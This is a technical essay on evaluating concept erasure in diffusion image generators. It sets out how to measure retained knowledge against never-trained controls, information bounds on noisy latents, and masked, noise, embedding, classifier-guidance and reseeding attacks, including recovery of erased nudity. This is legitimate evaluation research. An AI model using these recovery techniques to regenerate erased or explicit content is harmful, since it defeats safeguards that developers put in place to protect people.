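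A hypothetical attack succeeds on 95% of inputs with the original model, 80% with the erased one and 70% with the never-trained one. The corrected difference is 80 − 70 = 10 points, and the share is 10/(95 − 70), or 0.4. Reporting only the 80% would make it look as if erasure had almost completely failed.

With 50 images per model, a typical number in these experiments, even that is uncertain. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

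$$\sqrt{\frac{E(1-E)}{n}+\frac{N(1-N)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{50}} \approx 0.086$$

or 8.6 points. A rough 95% interval runs from −7 to 27 points. The share has a standard error of about 0.28, so it could be anywhere from nothing to almost everything. We would need about 150 images per model before a gap of 10 points was twice its standard error.

Variation between models that never saw the concept adds to this error. If retraining the control typically changed $N$ by 5 points, the standard error with a single control would rise from 8.6 to about 10. The added error would shrink with more controls but not with more images.

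The share is useless when $O$ and $N$ are close. If the attack succeeds on 48 of 50 images with the original model and 47 with the never-trained one, one more or one fewer success with the erased model changes the share by 1. In that case, the attack can't detect knowledge of the concept. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses retrained models for a similar purpose, to check whether a test can miss a deletion even when it is exact.

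In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, $O$ and $E$ were both 96% for churches. The share would be 1 if $N$ were 50%, and undefined if $N$ were also 96%.

$E$ can also fall below $N$ if the edit damaged the model's general ability to reproduce pictures, as STEREO's may have. Such damage could hide some retained knowledge. Running the attack on unrelated pictures, such as kitchens, helps detect the damage. If the erased model scores 15 points below the never-trained one on kitchens but only 5 points below it on churches, it may still contain some knowledge of churches.

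### The same pictures and the same effort

The standard error above assumes that each model gets its own random sample of pictures. Using the same pictures for every model is better because some churches are easy for any model to copy and others are hard, and a shared set removes most of that variation from the comparison.

Let $b$ be the number of pictures on which only the erased model succeeds, and $c$ the number on which only the never-trained one does. The difference is still $E-N=(b-c)/n$, but its standard error is now

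$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the example, the erased model succeeds on 40 pictures and the never-trained one on 35. If their successes were unrelated, we would expect $b=12$ and $c=7$, which again gives a standard error of 8.6 points. If they mostly succeeded on the same pictures, with $b=6$ and $c=1$, the standard error would be 5.1 points. Pairing only requires keeping the result for each picture, but it can't fully make up for a small sample. Even with $b=5$ and $c=0$, a split this one-sided would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

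For an inversion attack, both models should receive the same target image, and each should compute its own seed from it. A seed computed with the erased model may fail in the model that never saw the concept just because their noise predictions differ. That failure would lower $N$ and look like evidence that the erased model retained the concept. Sharing an autoencoder also helps because it makes the target latents identical. Blank Canvas Diffusion has its own autoencoder, which keeps art out of the model but makes the comparison less exact.

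In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of images that the same erased model makes from the same prompt and noise. For one image in each pair, they take the original model's internal response to the concept and add part of it to the erased model's activations during generation. As a further control, they add random directions of matched size. For cats erased with UCE, the concept's direction succeeded in 76% of cases and the random one in none. For bicycles erased with another method, SDErasure, the rates were 81% and 44%, so much of the effect there came from disturbing the model at all.

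The random directions control for the effect of disturbing the model, but not for the information in the added direction. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this direction contains information about the concept from the original model, and that the erased model may be building the concept from that information. A separately trained control wouldn't help much, because the same direction would probably represent something else in its activations. The invented-concept design would work better. Its control, which was never trained on the concept, is the model the experimenter copied, so most internal features of the control and the copy should still match.

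The attacker also has to put the same effort into each model, because settings can change the score a lot even when the model and the paintings stay the same. When Ren and colleagues tested their adapter on restyling existing images, one term in the training loss raised the photograph-only model's style score from 0.14 to 0.29, and a larger adapter lowered it from 0.29 to 0.21. They chose settings that suited this model, which may partly explain why their adapter did worse on Stable Diffusion.

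Relearning attacks are just as sensitive to the attacker's training settings. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports that an attack on language models had almost no effect when the learning rate was ten times lower. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), a method designed to resist relearning had no clear advantage over other methods on Stable Diffusion once the attacker used Adam, a standard optimiser.

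Using identical settings on every model can be unfair, because the best learning rate for an erased model may be a poor one for a never-trained model. The experimenter should try the same number of settings on each model, choose the best for each on a separate set of pictures, and then run the test. If the experimenter tunes only on the erased model, $N$ will be too low, and some of the benefit of tuning will look like retained knowledge.

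## How much of the concept is already in the input?

Training a model without churches is expensive. Running the detector on the attacker's input costs almost nothing, and it can show how much of a success was there before the erased model did anything. If $v_i$ is the picture visible in the $i$-th input, the input-only score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(v_i)$$

For a whole image, $v_i$ is that image. For a masked image, it is the image with the hidden part painted flat grey, and for an unfinished latent, it is the image the decoder produces from it. If an attack scores 90% and its inputs already score 85%, an erased model that returned every input unchanged would score almost as high.

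The input-only score can be misleading for seed latents. An inverted seed decodes to something like static, so it would score close to 0% even though it can regenerate the whole picture. The target image's own score is a better measure here. For the pictures that Weng and colleagues inverted, that score was 96.1%.

A classifier trained on latents can detect evidence that a detector trained on ordinary pictures misses. In the dog-face model, a linear classifier told seeds of human faces from seeds of dogs 97% of the time. We can convert an accuracy $p$ on an even yes-or-no split into a minimum amount of information:

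$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An accuracy of 97% means the seeds carried at least about 0.81 bits of the one bit needed to tell which kind of picture they came from.

The word "church" identifies the concept perfectly but doesn't show what a church looks like. A model never trained on churches could do little with the word but a lot with an outline of a steeple. So we also need to know how much of the picture an input can hold.

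### An information budget

An inverted seed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers. At half precision, each takes 16 bits, so the seed takes up 262,144 bits, or one bit for every pixel of a 512-by-512 picture. This is roughly the size of a compressed photograph.

If the attacker blurs the picture with fresh random noise instead, we can calculate a much lower limit. Take one entry of the noisy latent, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The information it carries about $z_0$ is its entropy minus the entropy of the noise alone. If the entries of $z_0$ have a variance of 1, so does the mixture, and no distribution with that variance has a higher entropy than a Gaussian, at $\frac12\log_2(2\pi e)$. The noise has an entropy of $\frac12\log_2(2\pi e(1-\bar\alpha_t))$. The difference is

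$$\frac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}=\frac12\log_2(1+\text{SNR}_t),\qquad \text{SNR}_t=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. A latent with $D$ entries can carry at most $D$ times as much:

$$I(z_0;z_t)\le\frac{D}{2}\log_2(1+\text{SNR}_t)$$

Neighbouring entries of a real latent partly repeat each other, so the true amount is lower.

The noise schedule determines the ratio. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023) gives Stable Diffusion's schedule as $\beta_t=(\sqrt{0.00085}\,(1-i)+\sqrt{0.012}\,i)^2$, where $i$ runs from 0 to 1 over the 1,000 steps. $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $1-\beta$ over all steps up to $t$. With $D=16{,}384$, this schedule gives the limits below. The last column shows the largest black-and-white grid that fits within each limit at one bit per square.

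| Noise step | Signal-to-noise ratio | Most the latent can hold | Grid of about that size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.38 | 3,800 bits | 62 × 62 |
| 600 | 0.19 | 2,090 bits | 45 × 45 |
| 800 | 0.039 | 450 bits | 21 × 21 |
| 900 | 0.015 | 170 bits | 13 × 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.0047 | 55 bits | 7 × 7 |

A crude drawing of a church with a steeple fits easily in the 62-by-62 grid, just about fits in the 21-by-21 grid, and hardly fits in the 7-by-7 grid. But identifying one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits, so even the noisiest latent can hold several times the information needed to identify the concept.

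These limits help answer part of the question. If an erased model starts from a 55-bit latent with null text and produces a detailed church, nearly all of the detail must have come from its weights. The input could have identified the concept, as a word would, but couldn't have encoded a church in any detail. Given the same input, a model never trained on churches would have only general knowledge of walls and windows and a faint hint of the layout. A 3,800-bit latent could contain a recognisable silhouette, so the same success would be much weaker evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights.

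The last step still holds some information about the image because Stable Diffusion's schedule never quite reaches pure noise. Broad information, such as overall colour and brightness, survives best. Each of the latent's four channels has 4,096 entries, and averaging over them reduces the noise by a factor of 64. At step 1,000, a difference of 1 in a channel's average before noising is therefore still more than four standard deviations of the averaged noise. *One More Step* (2023) explains that rescaling the schedule to make the final signal exactly zero destroys this low-frequency information.

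Models also learn to rely on the leftover signal. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) calls it "mean leakage" and reports that the ratio of noise to signal had to reach between 136 and 317 before the model stopped relying on it. Stable Diffusion's schedule stops at about 14.6. The same averaging argument gives a threshold near 126 for the larger images in that paper, which roughly agrees with the reported range.

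The step number alone doesn't show how much evidence an attacker supplied. On a rescaled schedule, the budget at the final step is zero instead of 55 bits. *Factorized-Dreamer* (2024) notes that the same noise leaves a much stronger signal in a video than in a single image, probably because neighbouring frames repeat each other. Experimenters should report the signal-to-noise ratio and the size of the latent.

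*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) uses a test of this kind. It encodes a reference image, adds noise up to 60% of the schedule, and has the erased model finish the picture without the text pathway. If the generator uses Stable Diffusion 1's schedule and latent size, the reference can contribute up to about 2,090 bits. That is enough for a rough outline of the object, which is a lot to supply when testing whether the model retains a concept.

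The audit's two scores could also conflict if a model copied the reference image. The first score measures how similar the output is to the reference, and the paper says that a genuinely unlearned model should score close to 1. A model that copied the reference would also score close to 1. The second score is a classifier's confidence that the output shows the original concept. It should be close to 0 after real unlearning, and a copy would fail this test.

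The bound requires noise that is independent of the picture, so it doesn't apply to inverted latents. Inversion computes the "noise" from the picture, and a seed at step 1,000 may therefore hold far more than 55 bits. The bound also doesn't apply to a latent that another model has partly denoised, because the sampler has been moving that latent towards a particular picture, and what looks like remaining noise may help to specify it.

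Selecting among outputs also adds evidence, though usually very little. If the attacker generates 24 images and keeps the one most like a church, as in Lu and colleagues' noise test, the choice adds at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits.

### Three tests with supplied pictures

Lu and colleagues ran several tests on seven kinds of erased model, with different tests supplying different amounts of visual evidence. They started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and erased ten objects and three artists' styles, one at a time. For objects, they counted the concept as having returned only if it was a standard image classifier's top prediction.

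The percentages in the table are averages over the objects. The second column is a CLIP similarity score for the filled-in square alone. Classifier guidance adds a separate network that steers generation towards the object. Among the erasure methods, RECE repeats UCE-style edits against embeddings that could bring the concept back. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to make the concept more likely, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

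| Model | Masked image, whole picture | Masked image, CLIP inside the square | Finished after 5 of 50 steps | Finished after 10 of 50 steps | Classifier guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 77.7% | 29.5 | 78.0% | 78.0% | – |
| UCE | 69.1% | 26.9 | 42.7% | 62.1% | 45.6% |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 26.8 | 37.8% | 54.8% | 47.8% |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 23.9 | 32.5% | 36.9% | – |
| RECE | 68.2% | 26.3 | 36.5% | 45.4% | 33.3% |
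| Task Vector | 66.8% | 25.9 | 2.4% | 6.1% | 30.2% |
| STEREO | 63.8% | 22.7 | 3.2% | 21.2% | 5.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 24.8 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 3.7% |

The classifier may have labeled too many images as churches. Lu and colleagues trained it on Imagenette, a small dataset with ten classes, of which church is the only building. A classifier limited to those classes would tend to call any large building a church. (The ten erased objects include airliners, which aren't in Imagenette, so the classifier may have had other classes.) An input-only score would share this bias, which is one reason to compute it for pictures of other buildings too.

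### Filling in a masked square

The masked images were 512 pixels wide, with a white square of 225 by 225 pixels in the middle, covering 19% of the picture. The erased models' scores of 62% to 69% are for the whole picture, but the score for the same pictures with the square left white is missing. If that score were 60%, for example, the erased models would have added 2 to 9 points. Without it, we can't tell whether a score of 69% means that the model painted part of a church or only that it didn't spoil the one already there.

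Lu and colleagues measured CLIP similarity inside the square alone, to keep the surroundings from inflating the score, and this changes the ranking of the models. ESD-u has one of the higher scores for the whole picture, but what it puts in the square resembles the object less than what gradient ascent puts there. A model can evidently score well on the whole picture while filling the square poorly.

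The CLIP scores are hard to interpret by themselves. Gradient ascent scores 24.8, close to the 24.3 for its images generated from the object's name alone, and the classifier finds the object in just 0.6% of those name-only images. UCE scores 26.9, well above the 22.4 for its name-only images. But a crop from the middle of a picture isn't the same kind of image as a full picture, and a model could raise the score by extending a visible stone wall, which requires no knowledge of churches.

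Some inpainting systems guarantee that the visible part of the input survives. The method in *Training-Free Inpainting Across Domains with a Frozen Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Wang and Yuan, 2026) pastes the original visible pixels back over the final output. A detector run on the whole picture then receives the attacker's pixels unchanged, however badly the model filled in the rest. This makes sense for photo editing, but a test of erasure should score only the pixels that the model generated.

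The order of masking and encoding also matters. An autoencoder's encoder mixes nearby pixels, so if an experimenter encodes an image of a complete church and then masks part of the latent, the cells around the masked area may still contain traces of what was removed. Wang and Yuan avoid this by building their reference latent from the visible pixels alone.

A mask's shape can also reveal the object. A hole cut along the outline of a church shows the model where the steeple was. At the resolution of Stable Diffusion's latents, a mask has 64 by 64 cells and can hold up to 4,096 bits, more than a picture blurred to step 500 holds. A plain square in the same position for every picture, like the one Lu and colleagues use, adds almost no information.

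### Finishing another model's picture

In the partial-completion test, the original model supplied the evidence by running the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, which decide much of an image's layout, and the erased model ran the rest. The model erased with STEREO never produced the erased object from a prompt alone, but it did in 3.2% of images after 5 steps by the original model and 21.2% after 10. For gradient ascent, the rate rose only from 0.6% with a prompt alone to 1.1% after 5 steps and 3.2% after 10.

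The erased model's weights are the same whether it takes over after 5 steps or 10, so the extra 19 points for UCE and 18 for STEREO come from the original model's five additional steps. ESD-u gained only about 4 points, so the same extra evidence doesn't help every model equally.

After 5 sampling steps the latent is at about noise step 900, and after 10 it is at about step 800. If these latents had been made by adding fresh noise to a picture, they could hold at most 170 and 450 bits about it, respectively. But they come from the original model's sampler, and when sampling is deterministic, each one already determines the complete picture that the original model would have produced. It is unknown how much of that picture an erased model can recover from the latent.

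A small change would make the bound apply to this test. The experimenter could let the original model finish its church image, add new noise to that image up to step 900 or 800, and then give it to the erased model. If UCE's score fell sharply, much of its 42.7% would have depended on information that the original sampler had left in the apparent noise. If the score stayed stable, that would suggest a faint layout was enough.

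The prompt complicates the comparison between methods. Lu and colleagues note that concepts returned with the original prompt, so the erased models still received the object's name while they finished the picture. UCE had redirected that name to empty text, so its model could continue the picture it was given. ESD trains the name to steer away from the object, so its lower scores may partly reflect stronger steering rather than less knowledge. Giving both models null text would remove this difference.

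Gradient ascent's low scores show that the supplied latents don't force every trained generator to produce the object. But this model is a poor substitute for one that was never trained on the object. Its erasure training directly penalised good noise predictions on pictures of the object, so it may spoil a half-finished church that a never-trained model would have completed. It had also lost much of its ability to draw unrelated things.

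STEREO's 21.2% doesn't show that the model retained knowledge of the objects, because after 10 steps some pictures may be complete enough for any competent generator to finish. Measuring retained knowledge requires subtracting the share that a model never trained on the objects would finish from the same latents.

The input-only score is awkward to measure here because the decoder turns a latent at step 900 into noise. An experimenter could use the original model to predict the finished picture, but the prediction would add that model's knowledge to the input being measured. A classifier trained on noisy latents would be better, and Lu and colleagues built one for a different purpose.

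### Attached parts that know the concept

Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier on latents to predict, at any noise level, whether a latent contains the erased concept. During generation it acts as a guide. At each step they calculate how the latent would have to change for the classifier to become more confident, and they move the latent a little in that direction. If $q(z_t,t)$ is the classifier's probability that the latent shows the concept, the change is roughly

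$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log q(z_t,t)$$

where $s$ sets the strength and $\sigma_t$ scales the change to the current noise level. In the results that Lu and colleagues report, the search covered 24 strengths. Classifier guidance alone recovered the object in 45.6% of images for UCE, 5.8% for STEREO and 3.7% for gradient ascent. With extra random noise as well, those figures rose to 75.6%, 20.3% and 4.1%.

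In this test, the attacker's starting latent can be pure noise, and the input-only score would then correctly be zero. But the classifier was trained on latents of churches, so at every step its gradients can indicate where a steeple should go and in which direction to change each of the latent's 16,384 values. The supplied evidence enters through the classifier's weights, and neither the input-only score nor the noise bound includes it.

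After erasure with Task Vector, the model produced the object in only 2.4% of images with 5 steps of help from the original model, and in 6.2% with learned embeddings. With classifier guidance, the figure was 30.2%. The guidance either recovered knowledge that the other tests had missed or supplied some of what the model lacked. The low scores for gradient ascent make it unlikely that the classifier can produce an object regardless of the model, but they don't settle how much it contributed in a less damaged one. Running the same guidance on a never-trained model would settle that question.

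Image encoders raise a similar problem. Some attachments let a user give a generator a reference picture in place of a text prompt. The encoder, often CLIP, turns the picture into a few vectors, which an adapter feeds into the generator's attention layers. One vector of 768 half-precision numbers has 12,288 bits, far fewer than a seed but still several times the limit for a picture blurred to step 500. The encoder was also trained on many pictures of churches, and the adapter has learned to translate the encoder's vectors into picture features. Some adapters have their own key and value matrices, so the signal bypasses the matrices that UCE edits.

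An adapter can contain the concept even when no reference picture is supplied, like the adapters that taught the photograph-only model to imitate painters. If someone attaches such an adapter to an erased model and the style returns, the adapter may be the only part that contains the style.

An inpainting system can bring in outside knowledge. Wang and Yuan distinguish generators trained specifically for inpainting from their own approach, which controls the latent during generation and leaves an ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged. The specialised generators have learned weights or input channels that the ordinary one lacks. If an experimenter edits the generator but attaches an unedited inpainting branch, a restored steeple could come from the branch.

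The experimenter therefore has to check what data each attached part was trained on. Where possible, the data for a guide or encoder should exclude the concept. For example, a guide trained to recognise "building" could test whether the erased model turns some buildings into churches by itself. If an attachment has to be trained on the concept, the experimenter also has to add it to the control model.

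### Changing the dose

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the noise level or mask size, and testing a single setting gives only one rate. Testing several settings gives a curve, like a dose-response curve in medicine, that shows how the success rate changes with the amount of supplied evidence, meaning the part of the picture that the attacker leaves intact.

The experimenter can add fresh noise to the same target images, up to steps 500, 600, 800, 900 and 1,000, and have each model denoise them with an empty prompt. The most informative noise levels are those at which the input-only classifier does little better than guessing, while the original model still produces the concept more often than it does from random noise.

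In an invented example, the original model produces churches in 40% of images at 170 bits, the erased model in 35%, and a model never trained on churches in 5%. At 3,800 bits, all three score between 90% and 95%. The results at 170 bits would be strong evidence that the erased model retains something about churches. The much higher scores at 3,800 bits would be almost no evidence of that.

With masks, the visible area determines how much of the concept the input supplies. Weng and colleagues varied both the timing of the replacement and the size of the region while tuning IRECE, the defence that replaces the object's region of a latent with noise. Replacing the region too early disrupted the layout of the whole image, and replacing it too late left the model too few steps to remove the object. Broad regions removed some of the surroundings, while narrow ones could leave traces of the object.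 They show these effects in example images but don't give success rates for each combination, so the success rate can't be plotted against timing or area.

Their results differed by category. With null text and the object's region replaced, cars still appeared in 63% to 82% of images from the three erased models, but trucks appeared in only 9% to 27%. Before the replacement, both rates were above 90%. A street with a gap in it may suggest a car more strongly than a truck, or the replaced region may have covered trucks more completely. Cars also survived erasure best under ordinary prompts, which suggests that the models had kept more knowledge of them. Tests at one noise level and one region size can't distinguish these explanations.

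A curve doesn't have to rise steadily either. In another test, Weng and colleagues learned embeddings with the original model and used them on erased ones. Adding slight random noise to the reference pictures raised success on ESD from 41.2% to 74.0%, even though the noise can only have obscured the pictures. They think it made the embeddings drift in meaning, away from what the erasure had suppressed, so changing the dose had also changed the kind of input. It therefore helps to run every dose on the original and never-trained models too, where such a shift should show up even though there is no erasure to evade.

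### Hiding the steeple

What a mask covers matters more than its size. Lu and colleagues' central square leaves a band of about 143 pixels uncovered along every edge. In a photograph of a whole church, the steeple and cross may well be visible in the top band. The square might hide only a stretch of wall, which any model that can generate buildings can fill in.

A better mask would cover the steeple, the cross and the pointed windows, and leave the lower walls, the street and the sky visible. The experimenter can check the mask with the input-only score. A classifier should label masked churches as churches about as often as it gives that label to similarly masked town halls. If it labels the churches that way more often, some identifying detail remains and the mask needs to be larger. A classifier trained on masked pictures makes this check more reliable, because it can learn clues that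 an ordinary one ignores, such as gravestones beside the wall.

The erased model then fills in both sets of pictures with null text, and the detector is run only on the filled region. If the model puts steeples on the masked churches and flat roofs on the town halls, it is using some clue that the classifier missed and knowledge of what that clue goes with. If it puts steeples on both, it may be drawing them on large stone buildings in general, which still requires knowing what a steeple looks like. This test is more informative than the 62% to 69% from the central squares, because the steeple can't have come from the visible pixels.

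Masks work less well for styles. Van Gogh's brushwork covers the whole canvas, so any visible corner shows it, and a model can extend a texture it was never trained on. Noise suits styles better because it destroys fine detail first and leaves the composition. If an erased model starts from a heavily noised image of a wheat field and returns thick, swirling strokes, the noise bound limits how much of that brushwork the input could have specified.

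## Does the output contain anything the input did not specify?

*Surplus* is any correct feature of the concept that was absent from the input and that a never-trained model doesn't add when it gets the same input. If a steeple is masked in the input and the erased model paints it correctly, the steeple may be surplus.

The added features must be correct because a model can also add many wrong ones, as the dog-face model did when fresh noise turned a human face into a dog. The comparison with a model never trained on the erased concept matters because any generator that has learned about buildings will add a roof to four walls.

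To measure surplus, an experimenter can list the details missing from the input before running the attack. Suppose the input is a photograph of Notre-Dame in Paris, cropped to show only the doors, and the list contains ten details from above the doors, such as the round window and the two square towers. If the erased model gets eight details right and the never-trained model gets three, the surplus is five out of ten.

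A model will get some details right by guessing. If each of ten details had four equally plausible versions and the guesses were independent, a model would get eight or more right about once in 2,400 attempts. Real details aren't independent, since a model that guesses the building's style will get several right together. The never-trained model's score is therefore a better baseline than this calculation.

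### Why a close match is weak evidence

Xiang and colleagues count TINA+'s close matches to its targets as recovered knowledge, but a perfect copy contains nothing the target did not specify. A model that retains knowledge of a subject should produce pictures that resemble the target about as much as any two pictures of that subject resemble each other. We would expect a much closer match from copying, so such a match counts against a claim of recovery.

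Pictures that the original model had memorised are an exception. Lu and colleagues found that a model erased with Task Vector still filled in recognisable versions of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Most of the painting was visible in the input, so this isn't strong evidence by itself. A close match to the rest of the painting would have been strong evidence if the input had been a tiny fragment.

Developers of personalised image generators, which make new pictures of a person from one or a few photographs, have had the same problem. *AnyPhoto* (2026) warns that scoring an output by its similarity to the supplied photograph rewards pasting, even when the prompt asks for a different pose or expression. It therefore compares each output mainly with a different picture of the same person. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) reports almost perfect identity scores for models that merely edit the reference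 image. *Meta-LoRA* (2025) leaves the supplied photograph out of the comparison, partly because face-recognition scores rise when two pictures share a pose or gaze.

*MYSTIQUE* (2026) gives reference values for such scores. For each of 240 people, it compares one supplied photograph with 24 held-back photographs of the same person. The average similarity is between 0.656 and 0.736 on three versions of the score, where 1 is a perfect match. A photograph of somebody else scores about 0.01.

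These figures also show why comparing the output only with held-back photographs isn't enough. A model that returned the supplied photograph unchanged would score between 0.656 and 0.736 against them, which *MYSTIQUE* treats as the level of a perfect result. We also need to compare the output with the supplied photograph, because a copy scores 1 against it, whereas a new picture of the same person should score about 0.7 in both comparisons.

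### Tests for surplus

An experimenter can ask for a pose, scene or composition that the input doesn't show. If the attacker supplies a photograph of a singer facing the camera and the erased model draws her in profile, the result is only weak evidence that the model retained knowledge of her. A general model of faces can estimate the shape of her nose from a frontal view, and personalised generators make new pictures of people who weren't in their training data. A new background is even weaker evidence, because a model can paste the supplied face onto a beach.

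Hidden identifying details are harder to guess. A model can't use general knowledge of faces to predict a scar on the cheek that faces away from the camera. The experimenter needs other photographs to check that the scar is drawn correctly, and should first confirm that the original model draws it when given the singer's name. If it doesn't, the erased model's failure to draw the scar isn't evidence that erasure removed that knowledge. The test can also miss coarse knowledge that the erased model still has, such as the singer's hair and the general shape of her face.

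To test variety, the experimenter runs the attack many times from one reference, changing only the random noise. If the reference has a spire and some outputs have domes or bell towers, the model may be drawing on wider knowledge of churches. If every output shows the same building, the model is probably copying the reference. But most measures of variety also count differences in weather, camera angle and brickwork, so scores can be high even when the type of church stays the same. A model that can generate many kinds of church may also produce only one if the reference dominates the output.

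Measuring the distance from each output to the nearest supplied image detects an attack that returns one of its inputs. Distances between unrelated photographs of churches show how far apart images are when neither is a copy. But cropping, mirroring or replacing the sky can move a copy far from its source. Blending can do the same, as when the dog-face model made new galaxies from seeds close to those of real ones. If the attacker used a guide or adapter trained on pictures of churches, the search should include those pictures too.

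The most demanding test is whether the model can produce members of the concept that the attack did not supply. Photographs of Notre-Dame don't show what the Sagrada Família looks like. If an attack supplies only Notre-Dame and the erased model then draws a recognisable Sagrada Família, the model almost certainly had that knowledge already. Failure is less informative because the attack may have recovered only some of what the model retains.

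### What one learned word can carry

A small input makes it easier to show that the output contains something the input did not specify. In their 2023 attack, Concept Inversion, Pham and colleagues fitted each learned embedding to pictures from an image search (6 for a style, 30 for an object and 25 for a person). For each object, the erased model then generated 500 new images from random noise.

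Averaged over ten objects, the share of recognisable images rose from 0.2% to 60.1% for ESD and from 2.9% to 59.4% for UCE, compared with 77.9% for the original model. Results varied widely between objects. With Forget-Me-Not, which suppresses attention to the concept, embeddings brought back gas pumps in 80.4% of images but churches in none.

An embedding's 12,288 bits, divided among 30 pictures, come to about 410 bits each, which is roughly the limit for a single picture blurred to noise step 800. The embedding also has to work from any random seed, so it can't fix the layout of one particular image. Most of the detail in 500 different pictures must therefore come from the weights, although some of it will be general detail that a never-trained model would also have.

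Weng and colleagues fitted a separate embedding to each reference image, so all 12,288 bits were available for a single image. This may partly explain why their success rates for ESD and UCE exceeded 90%, though they also used different categories and a different detector.

Pham and colleagues recognised that their attack would prove little if an embedding could produce things a model had never learned, so they ran two controls. In the first, they searched Stable Diffusion's training data for four film characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times, Gwen Stacy appeared rarely, and Spiderman 2099 didn't appear at all because his film came out after the dataset. Embeddings worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099 than for the other two. The second control was the handwritten-digit test, in which the embedding for 0 also worked worse on the model trained without that digit.

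Pham and colleagues illustrate both controls with example images rather than success rates, so we can't subtract a baseline from the 60.1%. The characters also differ in how hard they are to draw. Still, the results are consistent with the later test in which the photograph-only model didn't produce Van Gogh's style from an embedding. These controls are better than any in the later inversion attacks on Stable Diffusion, even though those attacks supply far more of the image.

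Pham and colleagues also tested directly for content the input did not specify by prompting for the recovered concepts in new scenes. The erased models' CLIP scores were similar to the original model's, so the embeddings weren't just reproducing one picture. But CLIP measures how well an image fits its prompt, so a church with the wrong kind of tower could still score well.

The embeddings also worked when Pham and colleagues moved them from the erased models to the original one. They conclude that erasure acts partly as an input filter, blocking the concept's name but not other inputs that produce it. This is plausible because the same vector seems to activate similar features before and after the edit. The embedding may also add something. In a study with 50 participants, the attack raised the average rating for how well images matched an artist's style from 1.31 to 3.85 out of 5, which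 was higher than the rating for the original model's images.

Lu and colleagues later repeated this kind of attack on seven types of erased model. The table also gives their noise test results and the accuracy on objects the edits were supposed to preserve.

| Erasure method | Object's name alone | Learned embedding | Extra noise, best image | Unrelated objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
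| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

Every row of the embedding column has the same amount of supplied evidence, so the range from 0.6% to 71.2% must reflect differences between the edited models. High rates are fairly good evidence of retained knowledge, but low rates are ambiguous. The three methods that resisted embeddings best also did the most damage to unrelated objects, and such damage can hide retained knowledge.

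### Extra noise and ordinary seeds

In the noise test, Lu and colleagues added fresh noise after each denoising step, which lets the sampler explore images it would otherwise miss. The test supplies no picture. The prompt contains the word "church", but the noise carries no information about what a church looks like, so if a church appears in the output, its details came from the model's weights.

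Keeping the best of 24 images adds almost no information about churches, but it can greatly raise the success rate. With ordinary prompts, 4.4% of the UCE model's images showed the erased object. If every image had that chance, 66% of sets of 24 would include at least one that showed it. The measured rate for the selected images was only 21.9%, probably because most of the successes came from a few objects and because the selected image wasn't always the one the classifier recognised.

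For UCE, selection alone might explain the whole increase. For ESD-u, the same calculation gives 21%, a little below the measured 27.7%. We would need to compare against the best of 24 ordinarily sampled images to measure what the noise adds. We should also apply the same selection to a model never trained on churches, because the classifier might label the most church-like of 24 town halls as a church.

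The test can still reveal concepts that optimised inputs do not. Task Vector scored higher with noise than with embeddings, and Lu and colleagues show individual cases, in models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO, where noise brought a concept back after the optimised attacks had failed.

Even the extra noise may be unnecessary. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, found that an erased concept can return when the user just draws another random seed. They generated one image for each of 200 prompts from a nudity benchmark, using the benchmark's fixed seed. They then generated 20 more per prompt with different random seeds, which gave another 4,000 images. The last column of the table covers only prompts that had passed with the fixed seed.

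| Model | Nudity, fixed seed | Nudity, 20 seeds | Reappearance after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

The overall rates barely change between one seed and twenty, so the fixed seed wasn't unusually favourable. But one clean image shows very little about a prompt. If a prompt produces nudity with 5% of seeds, a single image will be clean 95% of the time, but at least one of 20 images will contain nudity about 64% of the time.

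Here the attacker supplies only the prompt. The seeds are independent of any picture, and the rates include every image, not just the best ones, so any explicit detail must come from the weights.

A nude image needn't reflect residual knowledge of nudity in the strict sense, because a model might assemble one from its general knowledge of people. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, still produced about half as many images with exposed body parts as version 1.4. UCE's 33.5% is about two fifths of the original model's rate. The prompts and detectors differed, and the filter may have missed some images, but the comparison suggests the floor for nudity could be high.

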